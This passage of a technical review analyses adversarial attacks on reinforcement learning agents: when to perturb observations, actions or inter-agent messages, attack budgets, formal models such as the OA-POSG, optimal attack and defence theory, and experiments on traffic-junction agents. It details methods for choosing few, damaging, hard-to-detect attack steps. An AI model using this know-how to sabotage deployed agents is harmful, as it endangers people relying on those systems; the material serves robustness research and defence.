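where s_t is the true observation at step t, δ_t is the perturbation, and b_t is 1 if the attacker uses it and 0 if not. The attacker chooses all the b's and δ's to minimise the agent's expected reward, with the sum of the b's no greater than a budget Γ. The b's settle when to attack and the δ's how. An exact solution is hard to find, because the number of schedules doubles with every extra step and each observation depends on everything that came before. Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut, attacking whenever their preference measure reached a threshold β.

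They tested it on five Atari games, against agents trained with DQN and A3C. Each perturbation was limited to 0.007 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They varied β to find the lowest attack rate that hurt the agent as much as attacking every step, which averaged 25% of steps. The A3C agents held up better than the DQN agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

Sun and colleagues objected that this rule considers only the current step and gives the attacker no direct control over the number of attacks. They proposed two replacements. The first, the critical point attack, is counterfactual:

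1. The attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, using about 20 million frames.
2. At each step, it predicts where the agent will be M steps later if nobody interferes.
3. It then predicts where the agent will be if an attack forces some other sequence of actions over the next N steps, and repeats this for every possible sequence.
4. A danger score, such as a car's distance from the centre of the road, compares each outcome with the undisturbed one. If the difference passes a threshold, the attacker carries out that sequence.

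The second replacement, the antagonist attack, trains another agent on the negative of the victim's reward to decide at each step whether to attack and which action to induce. This removes the need for a danger score, which somebody has to design for each task. Sun and colleagues had tried using the reward as the score, but predictions of the reward became inaccurate over longer horizons.

They tested these attacks on two Atari games, the racing simulator TORCS and four simulated robots, and compared them with Lin and colleagues' rule where that rule could run. The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to make the agent fail.

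| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Lin and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | not reported | about 80 |
| Four simulated robots | not reported | 1 to 5 | not applicable |

In Breakout and Pong, it took two wrong moves in a row to make the agent miss the ball, because the paddle could still reach it after one. A single-step measure can easily fail to detect such an opportunity, since the first mistake may not look very harmful by itself.

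In the racing task, the critical point attack concentrated on a corner, where the car was unstable, while the threshold rule often attacked on a straight. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent earns more reward on the straight and so strongly prefers its chosen action there, even though a mistake does little damage. The strength of the agent's preference is therefore an unreliable measure of how much damage a mistake would do.

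The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues' abstract compares their one or two steps with the state of the art, and their introduction says the earlier rule attacks 25% of an episode. But when they ran that rule themselves, it needed only 9.0% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. In Pong, that was six steps, which implies a stretch of about 67, so the counts seem to cover one rally or one life, not a whole game. Lin and colleagues' 25% was the share of steps they had to attack to reduce the agent's total reward as much as constant attack did, which is a more demanding goal than making it lose one ball. For the Atari games, the fairest comparison is probably two steps for Sun and colleagues' attack against five or six for the earlier rule.

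The racing result, one step against about 80, also compares attacks on different agents. Lin and colleagues' rule needs discrete actions, so Sun and colleagues trained a separate agent for it, with a different algorithm and only seven steering positions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the agents rather than the attacks.

Attacking fewer steps can also require much more computation between attacks. In the racing task, the attacker tried 200 steering angles at every time step and looked three steps ahead, making about 600 predictions before deciding whether to attack. Schott and colleagues say that both of Sun and colleagues' methods need one forward pass through a network at run time, but that seems right only for the antagonist. The attacker's predictions were also imperfect, and it identified critical moments in the racing task with 81.5% accuracy.

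Neither Lin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested their attacks against a detector. They used the number of attacked steps as a proxy for stealth, which is reasonable if the perturbations are equally conspicuous. But a monitor for sudden changes of action could detect one large change more readily than 80 slight ones.

### Learning when to attack, and what to build on

The antagonist obeys a hard limit on the number of attacks. Li and colleagues instead train an attacker that pays a price for each one. At every step, it chooses between two actions, "None" and "Attack", and part of its reward is

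success rate − attack rate

where the success rate is the share of its attacks so far that changed the victim's action. An attacker that has interfered at 10 of 100 steps and changed the action 8 times gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. One that interferes at all 100 steps and succeeds every time gets nothing.

By itself, this reward would encourage attacks on the empty road, where actions are easiest to change. Li and colleagues therefore add a long-term reward, which measures how far the victim's accumulated reward has fallen from an upper bound toward a lower one. A weight balances the two rewards. The attacker's owner no longer has to pick a threshold by hand but must pick this weight, which also affects how often the attacker strikes.

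The most recent work in this line coordinates perturbations across time steps. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods pay too little attention to how each perturbation relates to previous ones. Their attacker uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to process recent history over time windows of several lengths. The short windows help it change the victim's next action, and the long ones help it keep pushing the victim in a consistent direction.

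A second component estimates each perturbation's advantage, or its likely contribution to the victim's eventual loss. With this estimate, the attacker can learn from records of mediocre attacks by favouring the perturbations that worked well. He and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, simulated control tasks and a football game. They report an improvement of about 3% over the existing attack that also accounts for future rewards. The trained network produces each perturbation in a single forward pass.

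The improvement is modest, but the method addresses a different problem from the others. In Lin and colleagues' notation, it chooses better δ's and does not change the b's. "Temporal" in the title refers to links between perturbations, not to a choice of steps, so an attack can be highly coordinated over time and still have the simplest possible tempo. An attack could combine coordinated perturbations with a choice of steps, for instance by attacking only when the estimated advantage is high.

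### Is one large change faster than many small ones?

Tempo concerns which time steps the attacker alters. In their 2023 models, Standen and colleagues record the size of the alteration separately, as magnitude. Suppose one attacker shifts the reported position of a nearby car by 5 centimetres at each of twenty steps, and another shifts it by a metre at just one of those steps. The total change is the same, but the single large shift has an attack rate of only 0.05. The first attack has the fastest possible tempo because it covers every step, although it sounds slower in ordinary speech.

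The separation is useful because the two attacks fail for different reasons, which a single number for "intensity" would hide. The twenty small shifts may all be too small to change a choice between stop and go. They could do more against a car with continuous steering, where slight errors can build up. The large shift is more likely to change an action, but also more likely to trip an alarm for impossible jumps.

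Attacker D puts a sticker on a road sign once, but the car may see it for thirty steps. Tempo describes the steps at which the victim's input is altered, so the attack covers all thirty, although D made only one decision. D also can't skip the tenth step without going back to the sign. Many of the timing rules above assume that the attacker can switch an alteration on and off at will, which is much easier with a hacked sensor than with a sticker.

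The same number of attacked steps can also cover different amounts of time in different environments, because the length of a step varies. In the robot simulations of Sun and colleagues, a step lasted about 4 milliseconds, so a five-step attack took about 20 milliseconds. For a car that chose a new action every half second, five steps would take two and a half seconds.

The effects of an attack can also last beyond the time steps attacked. If the agent has a memory, one false observation may influence its choices for many steps. Standen and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could target the memory for this reason. The tempo would still be a single step, so a record of the attack should list the duration of its effects separately.

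### Budgets, and attacking at most five times

A budget and a tempo are easy to confuse because both restrict the number of attacked steps. The budget is a limit on what the attacker can do or is willing to risk, and many attacks with different tempos can fit within it. Someone testing a defence should normally fix the budget and search for the worst tempo within it. Someone investigating an incident sees only the steps the attacker chose, and can't infer from them how many more the budget allowed.

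A threshold only loosely determines how many steps are attacked. Lin and colleagues note that β is related to the budget Γ, but the number of steps that pass a given threshold varies between episodes. Standen and colleagues tried to control the attack rate by choosing thresholds from episodes without an attack, but this worked less well than they expected. They think that the attack itself changes which situations the agent gets into. For example, a successful attack might leave a car in the middle of the crossing, where the next action matters even more, so the rule immediately triggers another attack.

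A limit of five attacks per episode poses a harder problem for any definition of tempo as a function of the present state. If the cars reach the same dangerous arrangement six times in one episode, a rule that depends only on the arrangement has to treat the sixth occasion like the first. Making the rule probabilistic doesn't help much, because an attacker who strikes at each of twenty steps with probability 0.25 makes five attacks on average but more than five in about 38% of episodes.

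Sun and colleagues enforce the limit with a counter that blocks any attack beyond it. Their antagonist observes only the current state, so it can't consider how many attacks remain when deciding whether to attack. Suppose an attack now would reduce the victim's reward by 2, and an attack at the next and final step would reduce it by 5 or by nothing, with equal chances. An antagonist with two attacks left should attack now, but one with a single attack left should wait, because waiting gives an average reduction of 2.5. The state of the road is the same in both cases, so the best decision depends on the number of attacks left.

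The natural fix is to include the number of attacks left in the state. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attacker's own problem is a decision process in a higher-level environment, called a meta-MDP, made up of the victim, its surroundings and the attacker's interference. In such a process, a rule based on the present state can be optimal if the state includes everything that affects the future. For an attacker limited to five attacks, that includes how many are left, from zero to five, so each situation on the road becomes six states for the attacker.

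Even Attacker B's simple schedule of attacking every fourth step is a function of the state only if the state includes a clock, because the traffic doesn't show how many steps have passed since the last attack. A clock also lets the attacker keep to five attacks by fixing the steps in advance, but it must count crowded crossings to attack only at the first five. The definition of tempo therefore works for all four families only if "situation" covers the attacker's own records as well as the state of the road.

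## Formal models that include the attacker

Whether a tempo rule can track time or count attacks depends on what the state contains, which researchers specify in a modelling framework. A framework lists the parts of a task as a tuple (an ordered list of mathematical objects) and defines how they interact. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues reviewed eight existing frameworks, concluded that none could describe an attack on messages between agents, and proposed two new ones.

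### From one agent to many

The simplest framework is the Markov decision process (MDP):

(S, A, T, R)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions and R the reward function. T is the transition function, which takes the current state and action and gives the next state, usually with some randomness. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent in an MDP observes the whole state.

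A real car can't see around corners. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) therefore adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, which determines what the agent observes:

(S, A, T, Ω, O, R)

The decentralised POMDP (DEC-POMDP) extends this to a team:

(I, S, {A_i}, T, {Ω_i}, O, R)

I is the set of agents, and the subscript i marks whatever belongs to agent i. The agents act simultaneously, so T, O and R depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions. All the agents share one reward. The cars at the junction fit this framework if a collision penalizes all of them equally.

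A stochastic game (SG) gives each agent its own reward, so that agents can compete, but lets everyone observe the whole state:

(I, S, {A_i}, T, {R_i})

The partially observable stochastic game (POSG) combines separate rewards with partial observation:

(I, S, {A_i}, T, {Ω_i}, O, {R_i})

The partially observable stochastic game is the most general of the five models. It reduces to a POMDP when there is only one agent, to a DEC-POMDP when all agents have identical rewards, and to a stochastic game (SG) when all agents fully observe the state.

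### Tampering with a single agent

None of these frameworks has an element for tampering. Three variants of the MDP add one, written v.

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) is (S, A, T, R, v), where v(s) is the state the agent perceives when the true state is s. Suppose the agent is driving a car and another car is on the crossing, but v(s) is an empty crossing. The agent chooses its action for the empty crossing, but the transition function T depends on the true state, so the agent will crash if it goes.

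The probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP) is the tuple (S, A, T, R, v, α). At each step, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. If α is 0.1, the adversary takes over at an average of two steps in a twenty-step episode. α is a basic form of tempo, with the same probability of attack in every state.

The noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP) is a tuple (S, A, T, R, v, Δ) in which the adversary distorts the agent's action by less than Δ. If the agent selects a braking force of 0.6 and Δ is 0.1, the brakes apply a force between 0.5 and 0.7.

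Standen and colleagues compared all eight frameworks with their five attack vectors:

| Framework | Altered observations | Altered actions | Altered messages | New messages | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| POMDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| DEC-POMDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| SG | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| POSG | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PR-MDP | No | Yes | No | No | No |
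| NR-MDP | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| SA-MDP | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The two games can express new messages because sending a message can be one of an agent's actions.

The MDP has "no" in every column, yet it was the most common framework in the literature. The survey cites 30 papers on attacks and defences that use it. These papers evidently could still describe the attacks they studied, presumably by defining each one separately from the MDP. A "no" in the table is therefore best read as meaning that the framework has no element for the attack, not that it cannot represent it.

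### The model for altered observations

The first of the two new frameworks is the Observation-Adversarial POSG (OA-POSG). It takes the seven elements of a POSG and adds four for each agent i:

- v_i, the perturbation function, produces the altered observation.
- Θ_i, the tempo function, determines whether the attacker interferes in state s.
- Δ_i, the magnitude, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single number in the observation.
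- Σ_i, the scope function, gives the set of numbers that the attacker changes in state s.

The full tuple has 11 elements:

(I, S, {A_i}, T, {Ω_i}, O, {R_i}, {v_i}, {Θ_i}, {Δ_i}, {Σ_i})

The agent then receives

o′_i = v_i(o_i, Δ_i, Σ_i(s)) if Θ_i(s) ≤ α, and o′_i = o_i otherwise.

The threshold α is not one of the 11 elements, so two researchers could agree on the entire tuple and still disagree about which steps the attacker alters. The rule triggers an attack when Θ is low, whereas in the 2026 model a high value means that an attack is likely. Anyone who copied a tempo function from one model to the other would therefore attack the wrong steps.

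Standen and colleagues don't explain α. It may come from the PR-MDP, where α is the probability of an attack. If Θ_i(s) were a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step, the rule would trigger an attack with probability α. The simplest fix is to add α to the tuple as a twelfth element.

To write Attacker B in this form, suppose three cars use the junction and B's victim is car 1. Each car sends the others two numbers. The first, d, is the sender's distance from the crossing in units of 50 metres. The second, g, is 1 if the sender is about to go and 0 if it is about to stop. B changes only what car 2 reports.

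| Element | Value for Attacker B |
|---|---|
| I | Cars 1, 2 and 3 |
| S | The cars' positions and latest messages, and a clock that counts from 1 to 4 and starts again |
| A_i | Stop or go, together with a message |
| T | Moves the cars, stores their messages and advances the clock |
| Ω_i and O | Each car's sensor readings, followed by the other two cars' messages |
| R_i | The same for every car: −10 per collision and −0.01 for each step a car spends in the system |
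| Θ_i | For car 1, 0 when the clock shows 4 and 1 otherwise; for the other cars, always 1 (with α = 0.5) |
| Σ_i | For car 1, {d₂, g₂}; for the other cars, empty |
| Δ_i | 0.4 for car 1 and 0 for the others |
| v_i | For car 1, raises d₂ by as much as Δ₁ allows; for the others, changes nothing |

Car 2 is 5 metres from the crossing and about to go, so it reports (0.1, 1). When the clock shows 4, car 1 receives (0.5, 1), so it places car 2 at 25 metres from the crossing. B can't change g₂ from 1 to 0 because the limit on any change is 0.4. The same limit, Δ₁, applies to every number in the observation, so the changes it permits depend on how the designer scaled those numbers.

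For attacker A, Σ₁ would contain sensor readings instead of message entries, and Θ₁ would be 0 in every state. The OA-POSG can therefore distinguish the two attackers, but this relies on the modeller's labels, because nothing in the tuple marks d₂ as part of a message.

The tempo function isn't strictly necessary. If Σ₁(s) is empty, no number changes, so a scope function that is empty at three steps out of four would describe the same attack. But a separate tempo function is convenient because it lets an experimenter vary the timing without changing anything else.

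### The model for altered actions

The Action-Robust POSG (AR-POSG) has ten elements:

(I, S, {A_i}, T, {Ω_i}, O, {R_i}, {v_i}, {Θ_i}, {Δ_i})

The action that reaches the environment is

a′_i = v_i(o_i, a_i, Δ_i) if Θ_i(s) ≤ α, and a′_i = a_i otherwise.

Δ_i now limits the distance between the original action and the altered one. The AR-POSG has no scope function, which makes sense for an agent that chooses only stop or go. But a car that steers and brakes outputs at least two numbers, and an attacker might be able to alter only one of them.

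Standen and colleagues kept the two models separate because they found no need for a framework that covers both kinds of tampering. They reason that attackers alter observations to change the agent's action, and an attacker who can alter actions does this directly.

That argument is convincing for an attacker who can force any action, but less so when the size of the perturbation is limited. Suppose a car plans to stop 1.5 metres before a line. One attack can make the line appear up to 1 metre farther away, and another can weaken the brakes, adding up to 1 metre to the stopping distance. Either attack alone leaves the car short of the line, but together they can take it half a metre past. The survey suggests, in its discussion of future research, that a combined attack might need a smaller perturbation of each kind.

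False observations can also prevent recovery. A car whose brakes failed at one step would normally detect that it was still moving and brake again at the next. An attacker who also altered the speed reading could stop the car from braking again.

The two models do allow some combinations. In an OA-POSG, an opponent can make legal moves while altering its victims' messages, the combination the survey recommends studying.

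### The merged model and its 14-element variant

The 2025 journal version of the survey introduced the Adversarial POSG (APOSG), a more general name that no longer singles out observations or actions. The 2026 model of Standen and colleagues is a variant for an attacker who alters some of the messages that one agent receives. Its full name is the Single-Victim Communication Perturbation APOSG (SVCP-APOSG), and it has 14 elements:

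(I, S, ℳ, Â, T, Ω̂, Ô, R̂, v^m, Θ^m, Δ^m, Σ_a, Σ_m, k)

The first eight elements describe the environment: the agents, the states, the messages agents can send (ℳ), the joint actions, the transition function, the joint observations, the observation function and the rewards. At each step, every agent chooses both a message and an action, and only the action affects the next state. In the conference version of the paper, Standen and colleagues identify these eight as a DEC-POMDP with communication, a framework they credit to a 2022 paper by Xue and colleagues.

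The other six describe the attack:

| Element | Meaning | Value for Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| v^m | Turns a message into an altered message | Raises the reported distance |
| Θ^m | Gives the probability of an attack in each state | 1 when the clock shows 4, otherwise 0 |
| Δ^m | Limits the distance between the original message and the altered one | 0.4 |
| Σ_a | Chooses the victim in each state | Always car 1 |
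| Σ_m | Chooses whose messages to alter | Always car 2 |
| k | Gives the number of messages altered | 1 |

This model suits B better than the OA-POSG does. Messages have their own element, so the difference between A and B no longer depends on the layout of the observation. The victim can also change from step to step. Because tempo is a probability, the model can represent B's fixed schedule differently from an attacker who interferes at random at the same average rate, for whom Θ^m is 0.25 in every state.

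The 2026 model measures magnitude differently. The 2023 limit applies to each number separately, while Δ^m limits the straight-line (L²) distance between whole messages. If an attacker changes each number in a ten-number message by 0.4, an OA-POSG with a limit of 0.4 allows it. The 2026 model with the same limit forbids it, because the L² distance is 0.4 times the square root of 10, or about 1.26. Comparing results therefore requires checking which kind of limit applied.

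The formal tempo function also differs from the rule used in the experiments, which computes a score from the victim's observation and attacks if the score exceeds a threshold φ. Like α, φ is not part of the tuple. The rule's output is binary, whereas the definition allows any probability of attack. The two can be reconciled if the sensors are noisy, because the same state can then produce different observations, and Θ^m(s) would be the probability that an observation's score exceeds φ.

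The definition of v^m is also too narrow for the attack in the paper, because v^m takes only a message as input. The attacker uses the gradient of the victim's network, which depends on everything the victim observes. For example, the most harmful change to car 2's message may be different when car 1's sensors show a clear road than when they show heavy traffic.

### Attackers with memories, budgets and goals

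In both the 2023 and 2026 models, tempo depends only on the current state, so the state has to include a clock for B's schedule and a counter to limit the number of attacks.

*Understanding minimal time attacks on reinforcement learning agents* (2025) criticises attacks on scattered "critical moments" because they require the attacker to interfere at arbitrary times, which is often unrealistic. A short burst of consecutive attacks may be easier to carry out. But a tempo rule can continue a five-step burst only if its input includes whether a burst has started and how many steps remain, and neither can be determined from the positions of the cars.

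Modeling is harder with several attackers. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) gives each attacker its own budget and each pairing of attacker and target its own cost. The method divides resources among targets within each step, then uses dynamic programming to spread the budgets over time. In an OA-POSG, the functions v_i, Θ_i and Σ_i are defined for each victim, so two attackers who target the same car are treated as one. The tuple has no terms for their separate budgets and costs.

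Another budget limits how many agents an attacker can compromise. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter the observations of m members of a team. An OA-POSG can describe an attack on any particular group of m agents by never triggering Θ_i for the others, but it has no element that represents the limit itself. If the junction has 20 cars and m is 3, the attacker can choose among 1,140 groups, and a defender would want to know about the most damaging one.

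The same paper calls an attack effective if it increases the system's safety cost, and measures stealth by how well the attack preserves the reward. Such an attacker wants the cars to take more risks while their rewards stay normal. The OA-POSG doesn't specify a goal for an outsider like B, because only the agents in I have reward functions. The 2026 paper describes the attacker's aims only in words, as doing the most damage possible with small changes, few altered messages and few attacked steps.

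These gaps arise because only one of the four elements that the OA-POSG adds, Δ_i, limits the attacker. The other three, v_i, Θ_i and Σ_i, record what the attacker chose to do. The model therefore describes one attack well, but a defender usually needs a description of everything the attacker could do.

### Could earlier frameworks represent these attacks?

In the survey's conclusion, Standen and colleagues list gaps in existing frameworks, including that they cannot model altered messages. They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, only their own frameworks can. Most of the premises of their argument look weaker on inspection.

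They reject the MDP and the POMDP because neither includes an adversary. But a POMDP can represent a fixed attack in its observation function. In an SA-MDP, the victim perceives v(s) while the environment continues from s, and a POMDP whose observation function returns v(s) gives the same result. The POMDP doesn't distinguish the attack from a faulty sensor, which is accurate from the victim's point of view but unhelpful to anyone studying attacks.

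The survey rejects the DEC-POMDP on the grounds that giving all agents one shared reward "prevents the existence of an adversarial agent". This is a limitation for an attacker that pursues its own goal and adapts to the team, but B can follow a fixed schedule without a reward. Lin and colleagues used a DEC-POMDP for their attack on a StarCraft team, and the survey itself lists a defence against malicious messages that uses one.

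The POSG is the hardest case for the survey's argument, because it already allows opponents with their own goals. Its observation function depends on the joint action, according to the survey's own definition, so one agent's action can change what another observes. To turn B into an ordinary agent:

1. Add B to I as a fourth agent, with a reward equal to the negative of the cars' reward.
2. Give B the actions "do nothing" and "add δ to d₂", where δ can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4.
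3. Let O work out the true observations and then apply B's change to car 1's.
4. Let T ignore B's action.

The result is a standard POSG that includes an attack on messages. Magnitude and scope are now limits on B's actions, and tempo is part of B's policy.

Agents in a POSG act simultaneously, so B would have to choose δ before seeing car 2's message. Splitting each time step in two solves this. In the first half, the cars act and the state stores their messages. In the second half, B acts before the messages arrive. The same method works for altered actions. The state stores each car's chosen action, and B replaces one of them before the environment responds.

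Other researchers already use such games to model attacks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) model an attack on a cooperative team as a POSG in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) trains hostile opponents for agents that see only part of their environment. It divides the attack into several smaller games and models each as a POSG.

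The claim about messages also conflicts with the survey's tables. They list a DEC-POMDP with communication as the framework for two defences by Xue and colleagues against altered messages. Xue and colleagues also modelled the contest between attacker and defender as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Because their attacker alters only its own messages, even a plain SG could represent it as an agent choosing different messages.

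In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) extended the state-adversarial approach, which deals with altered observations, to groups of agents. Their preprint appeared only a month before that of the survey by Standen and colleagues, who could hardly have taken it into account.

The new models therefore seem to make attacks more explicit without expressing any that standard games can't. This is still useful, because if B is an ordinary agent in a POSG, its timing is only implicit in its policy, and a reader may struggle to tell whether two papers used the same tempo. An OA-POSG requires authors to state it. However, computing the best attack or defence will probably require translating the model back into a standard game, and even standard games can be difficult to solve. In *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable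 Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, Hammar and Alpcan study games between two adversaries in which one sees only part of the state. The solution depends on that player's belief about the state, and this belief can vary continuously and in many dimensions.

### Computing the best attack

McMahan and colleagues instead model the attack as a problem for the attacker to solve. They divide each time step into four moments, at which the attacker can replace the state, the observation, the action and the reward, in that order. At each moment, the attacker must choose from a permitted set. If that set contains only the true observation, for example, the attacker can't alter the observation at that step.

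The permitted sets limit the magnitude and scope of attacks and can also rule out attacks in certain states. The attacker's policy determines its actions within these limits. Unlike the OA-POSG, the framework therefore separates what the attacker can do from what it chooses to do. It also includes the attacker's goal, as a reward function g. An attacker who only wants to harm the victim has g = −r, where r is the victim's reward.

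If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is the meta-MDP mentioned earlier, an ordinary MDP whose states record what has happened so far within the current time step:

- s, before the attacker replaces the state
- (s, o), once there is an observation
- (s, o, a), once the victim has chosen an action
- (s, o, a, r), once there is a reward

A task with 100 states, 50 observations, 2 actions and 3 possible rewards has 100 + 5,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 = 45,100 meta-states. One step of the original task takes four steps in the meta-MDP, so the discount factor becomes γ to the power 1/4. If γ is 0.99, the new discount factor is about 0.9975.

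An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can find an optimal attack with standard planning methods. One who doesn't can learn it by interacting with the victim, using standard reinforcement learning. When the number of possible rewards is finite, the computation takes polynomial time. The attacker can also combine any of the four kinds of tampering, including altered observations and actions, which the 2023 models treat separately.

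McMahan and colleagues note that their results extend to several victims if they are treated as one victim with a large set of joint actions. Twenty cars that can each stop or go have more than a million joint actions, and the number of joint observations would usually be far higher. So even if the best attack can be computed in polynomial time, computing it for a busy junction may be impractical.

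### Why the best defence is harder

A victim that prepares for one known attack may fail against a different one. McMahan and colleagues therefore define the best defence as the policy that does best when the attacker knows it and responds optimally. This makes the problem a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other reacts. They show that it can be modelled as a partially observable, turn-based game between the victim and the attacker.

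If the attacker can alter observations, finding an optimal or even near-optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so most computer scientists would expect no efficient method to exist. The problem is hard even when the attack is fixed and known, because the victim must still act well on unreliable observations, which amounts to solving a POMDP. The attacker's task is easier because, in this model, it sees the true state as well as everything the victim sees and does.

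The problem is much easier if the environment is fully observable and the attacker can't alter what the victim perceives. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, McMahan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works backwards from the last step. At each step, it finds the attacker's best response to every action the victim might choose in each state, then selects the action with the best outcome for the victim after that response. It uses the results from later steps to evaluate actions at earlier ones.

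One example of the theory uses a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each further step it stays there, and loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so an unattacked agent scores 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions near the other corners.

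| Attack on the original policy | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Altered perception | −100 |
| Altered state | 0 |
| Altered actions | −160 |

Moving the agent directly did the least damage of the three attacks, although it seems the most powerful, because an agent dropped into lava immediately walked out. The defence algorithm found a route between the two unmonitored regions that still scored 3 under the strongest attack. This worked because the agent had information on where the attacker could strike and a route of the same length that avoided those places. The cars at the junction all have to cross the same few squares, so they may not have a safe alternative.

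According to the theory, defences against altered observations and altered actions can differ in how hard they are to compute. This is a further reason to distinguish the two, which Standen and colleagues don't mention. A and B don't differ in this way, because both alter what the victim observes. The efficient method wouldn't apply to the junction's cars even if the attacker could only override their brakes, because each car sees only part of the road.

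## What experiments on communicating agents show about tempo and target choice

Standen and colleagues' 14-element model has separate entries for the victim, the altered messages and the attacked steps. In their 2026 experiments, they treated these entries as the attacker's choices and measured how much the damage depends on choosing well.

### Five tasks and two ways of communicating

The experiments used five tasks. In a navigation game, three agents must find a location on a grid and gather there. In two versions of a predator-prey game, three predators cooperate to catch six prey that move at random. One version allows only horizontal and vertical moves, and the other adds diagonal moves and doesn't confine the animals to grid squares. The last two tasks are traffic junctions, one with a single intersection and up to five cars, and the other with four intersections and up to 20 cars.

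The agents communicated in one of two ways. With observation sharing, each agent sent the others what it observed. With Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), agents learned what to send, but each message had to be one of four pairs of numbers, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1).

The attacker knows everything about the agents' networks. At each attacked step, it picks one victim and alters some of the messages that victim receives, moving them by a distance of at most 1. Standen and colleagues compared attacks at rates of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 across five tasks and two ways of communicating, for a total of 30 scenarios.

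The baselines were the six threshold rules described earlier, all designed for attacks on a single agent. To use them against a team, the researchers computed each rule's score for every agent and attacked the agent with the highest score. The baseline attacks altered randomly chosen messages.

### Finding the most sensitive message

The new method replaces the six scores with one based on gradients. The attacker starts with a loss function whose value rises as the agent gets closer to acting as the attacker wants. For each number in a message, the attacker computes how strongly a tiny change would affect this loss. The message's score is the sum of the absolute values of these sensitivities.

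Suppose the attacker can alter one message per step. Car 1 receives a message with sensitivities of 0.3 and −0.5, which scores 0.8, and another that scores 0.2. The most sensitive message to car 2 scores 1.1. The attacker uses these scores to choose car 2 as the victim and that message as the target. It attacks at that step if 1.1 exceeds a preset threshold.

The result depends on the loss function. The usual "untargeted" loss rewards any change of action. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives: a maximum loss, which favours the action the agent considers worst, and a weighted loss, which favours each action in proportion to how much worse it is than the best one. (Their printed formula for the maximum loss uses a difference between Q-values where this description calls for the worst action's own Q-value, which is presumably a slip.)

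### Equal success, very different damage

The new method had the greatest impact in half of the 30 scenarios, where Standen and colleagues report a mean improvement of 42% over the baselines. This average leaves out the other half, where an older rule did as well or better.

The large junction with observation sharing shows the widest differences. Without an attack, the cars' average reward was −28.2.

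| How the attacker chose victim and step | Reward at rate 0.25 | Reward at rate 0.5 | Reward at rate 0.75 | Attacks that changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, maximum loss | −152.2 | −218.4 | −177.6 | 99% |
| New method, weighted loss | −169.8 | −210.6 | −190.4 | 99% |
| Largest minus smallest Q-value | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 | 96% |
| Largest Q-value | −68.8 | −58.0 | −43.6 | 100% |
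| Ratio of extremes | −29.1 | −29.4 | −29.2 | 100% |
| Skew | −28.5 | −29.5 | −30.8 | 100% |

The table omits variance and largest minus second largest, which match largest minus smallest when there are only two actions.

All the attacks in the table changed the victim's action nearly every time, but the damage ranged from almost nothing to a ninefold increase in the penalty. The ratio rule changed the action at every attacked step, yet at the lowest attack rate the cars averaged only 0.17 collisions, compared with 0.14 without an attack. Under the largest-minus-smallest rule at the highest rate, they averaged 22 collisions. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone would place the nearly harmless ones slightly above the most destructive one.

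The ratio rule's erratic behaviour with negative Q-values may explain why it had so little effect. If the road is empty and the choice between stop and go hardly matters, the two actions might be worth −5 and −5.01, which gives a ratio of about 1.25. If a wrong choice would cause a crash, the values might be −5 and −15, which gives a ratio of about 0.36. An attacker who waits for a high ratio would therefore attack when the road is empty. The skew rule failed because its score is always zero at a junction.

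In the small junction, the attacks that changed the agent's action less often did more harm. At the lowest attack rate, the ratio rule changed every action it attacked but lowered the reward only from −1.33 to −1.42. The new method with weighted loss changed 39% of the actions it attacked and lowered the reward to −3.62. Actions are probably easiest to change when the agent rates its options almost equally.

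### The loss function also chooses the steps

Standen and colleagues also tested their method with different loss functions, and with random messages in place of the highest-scoring ones. In the large junction, the choice of loss function had a very large effect, while the choice of message had little. With the untargeted loss, the reward stayed around −31 at every rate.

This is surprising at first because, with only two actions, all three loss functions have the same objective. The largest-minus-smallest attack also used the untargeted loss to craft its perturbations, and it changed 96% of the actions it attacked.

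A likely explanation is that the loss function affects the sensitivity scores. Let p be the softmax probability of the preferred action. If a small change in a message shifts the gap between the two Q-values by g, the untargeted loss changes by (1 − p) · g, and the other two losses change by p · g. At an empty crossing with a gap of 0.01, p is about 0.5, so all three scores are about 0.5g. At a dangerous crossing with a gap of 10, p is almost 1, so the untargeted score falls to about 0.00005g, while the others rise to about g. The untargeted version would therefore choose empty crossings, where a changed action does almost no harm.

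This can't be the whole explanation, because the untargeted version did considerable damage in the small junction, lowering the reward to −9.49 at the highest rate. But it shows why a description of tempo needs to give the exact score that triggers an attack, since "attacks when the gradient is large" could describe either version.

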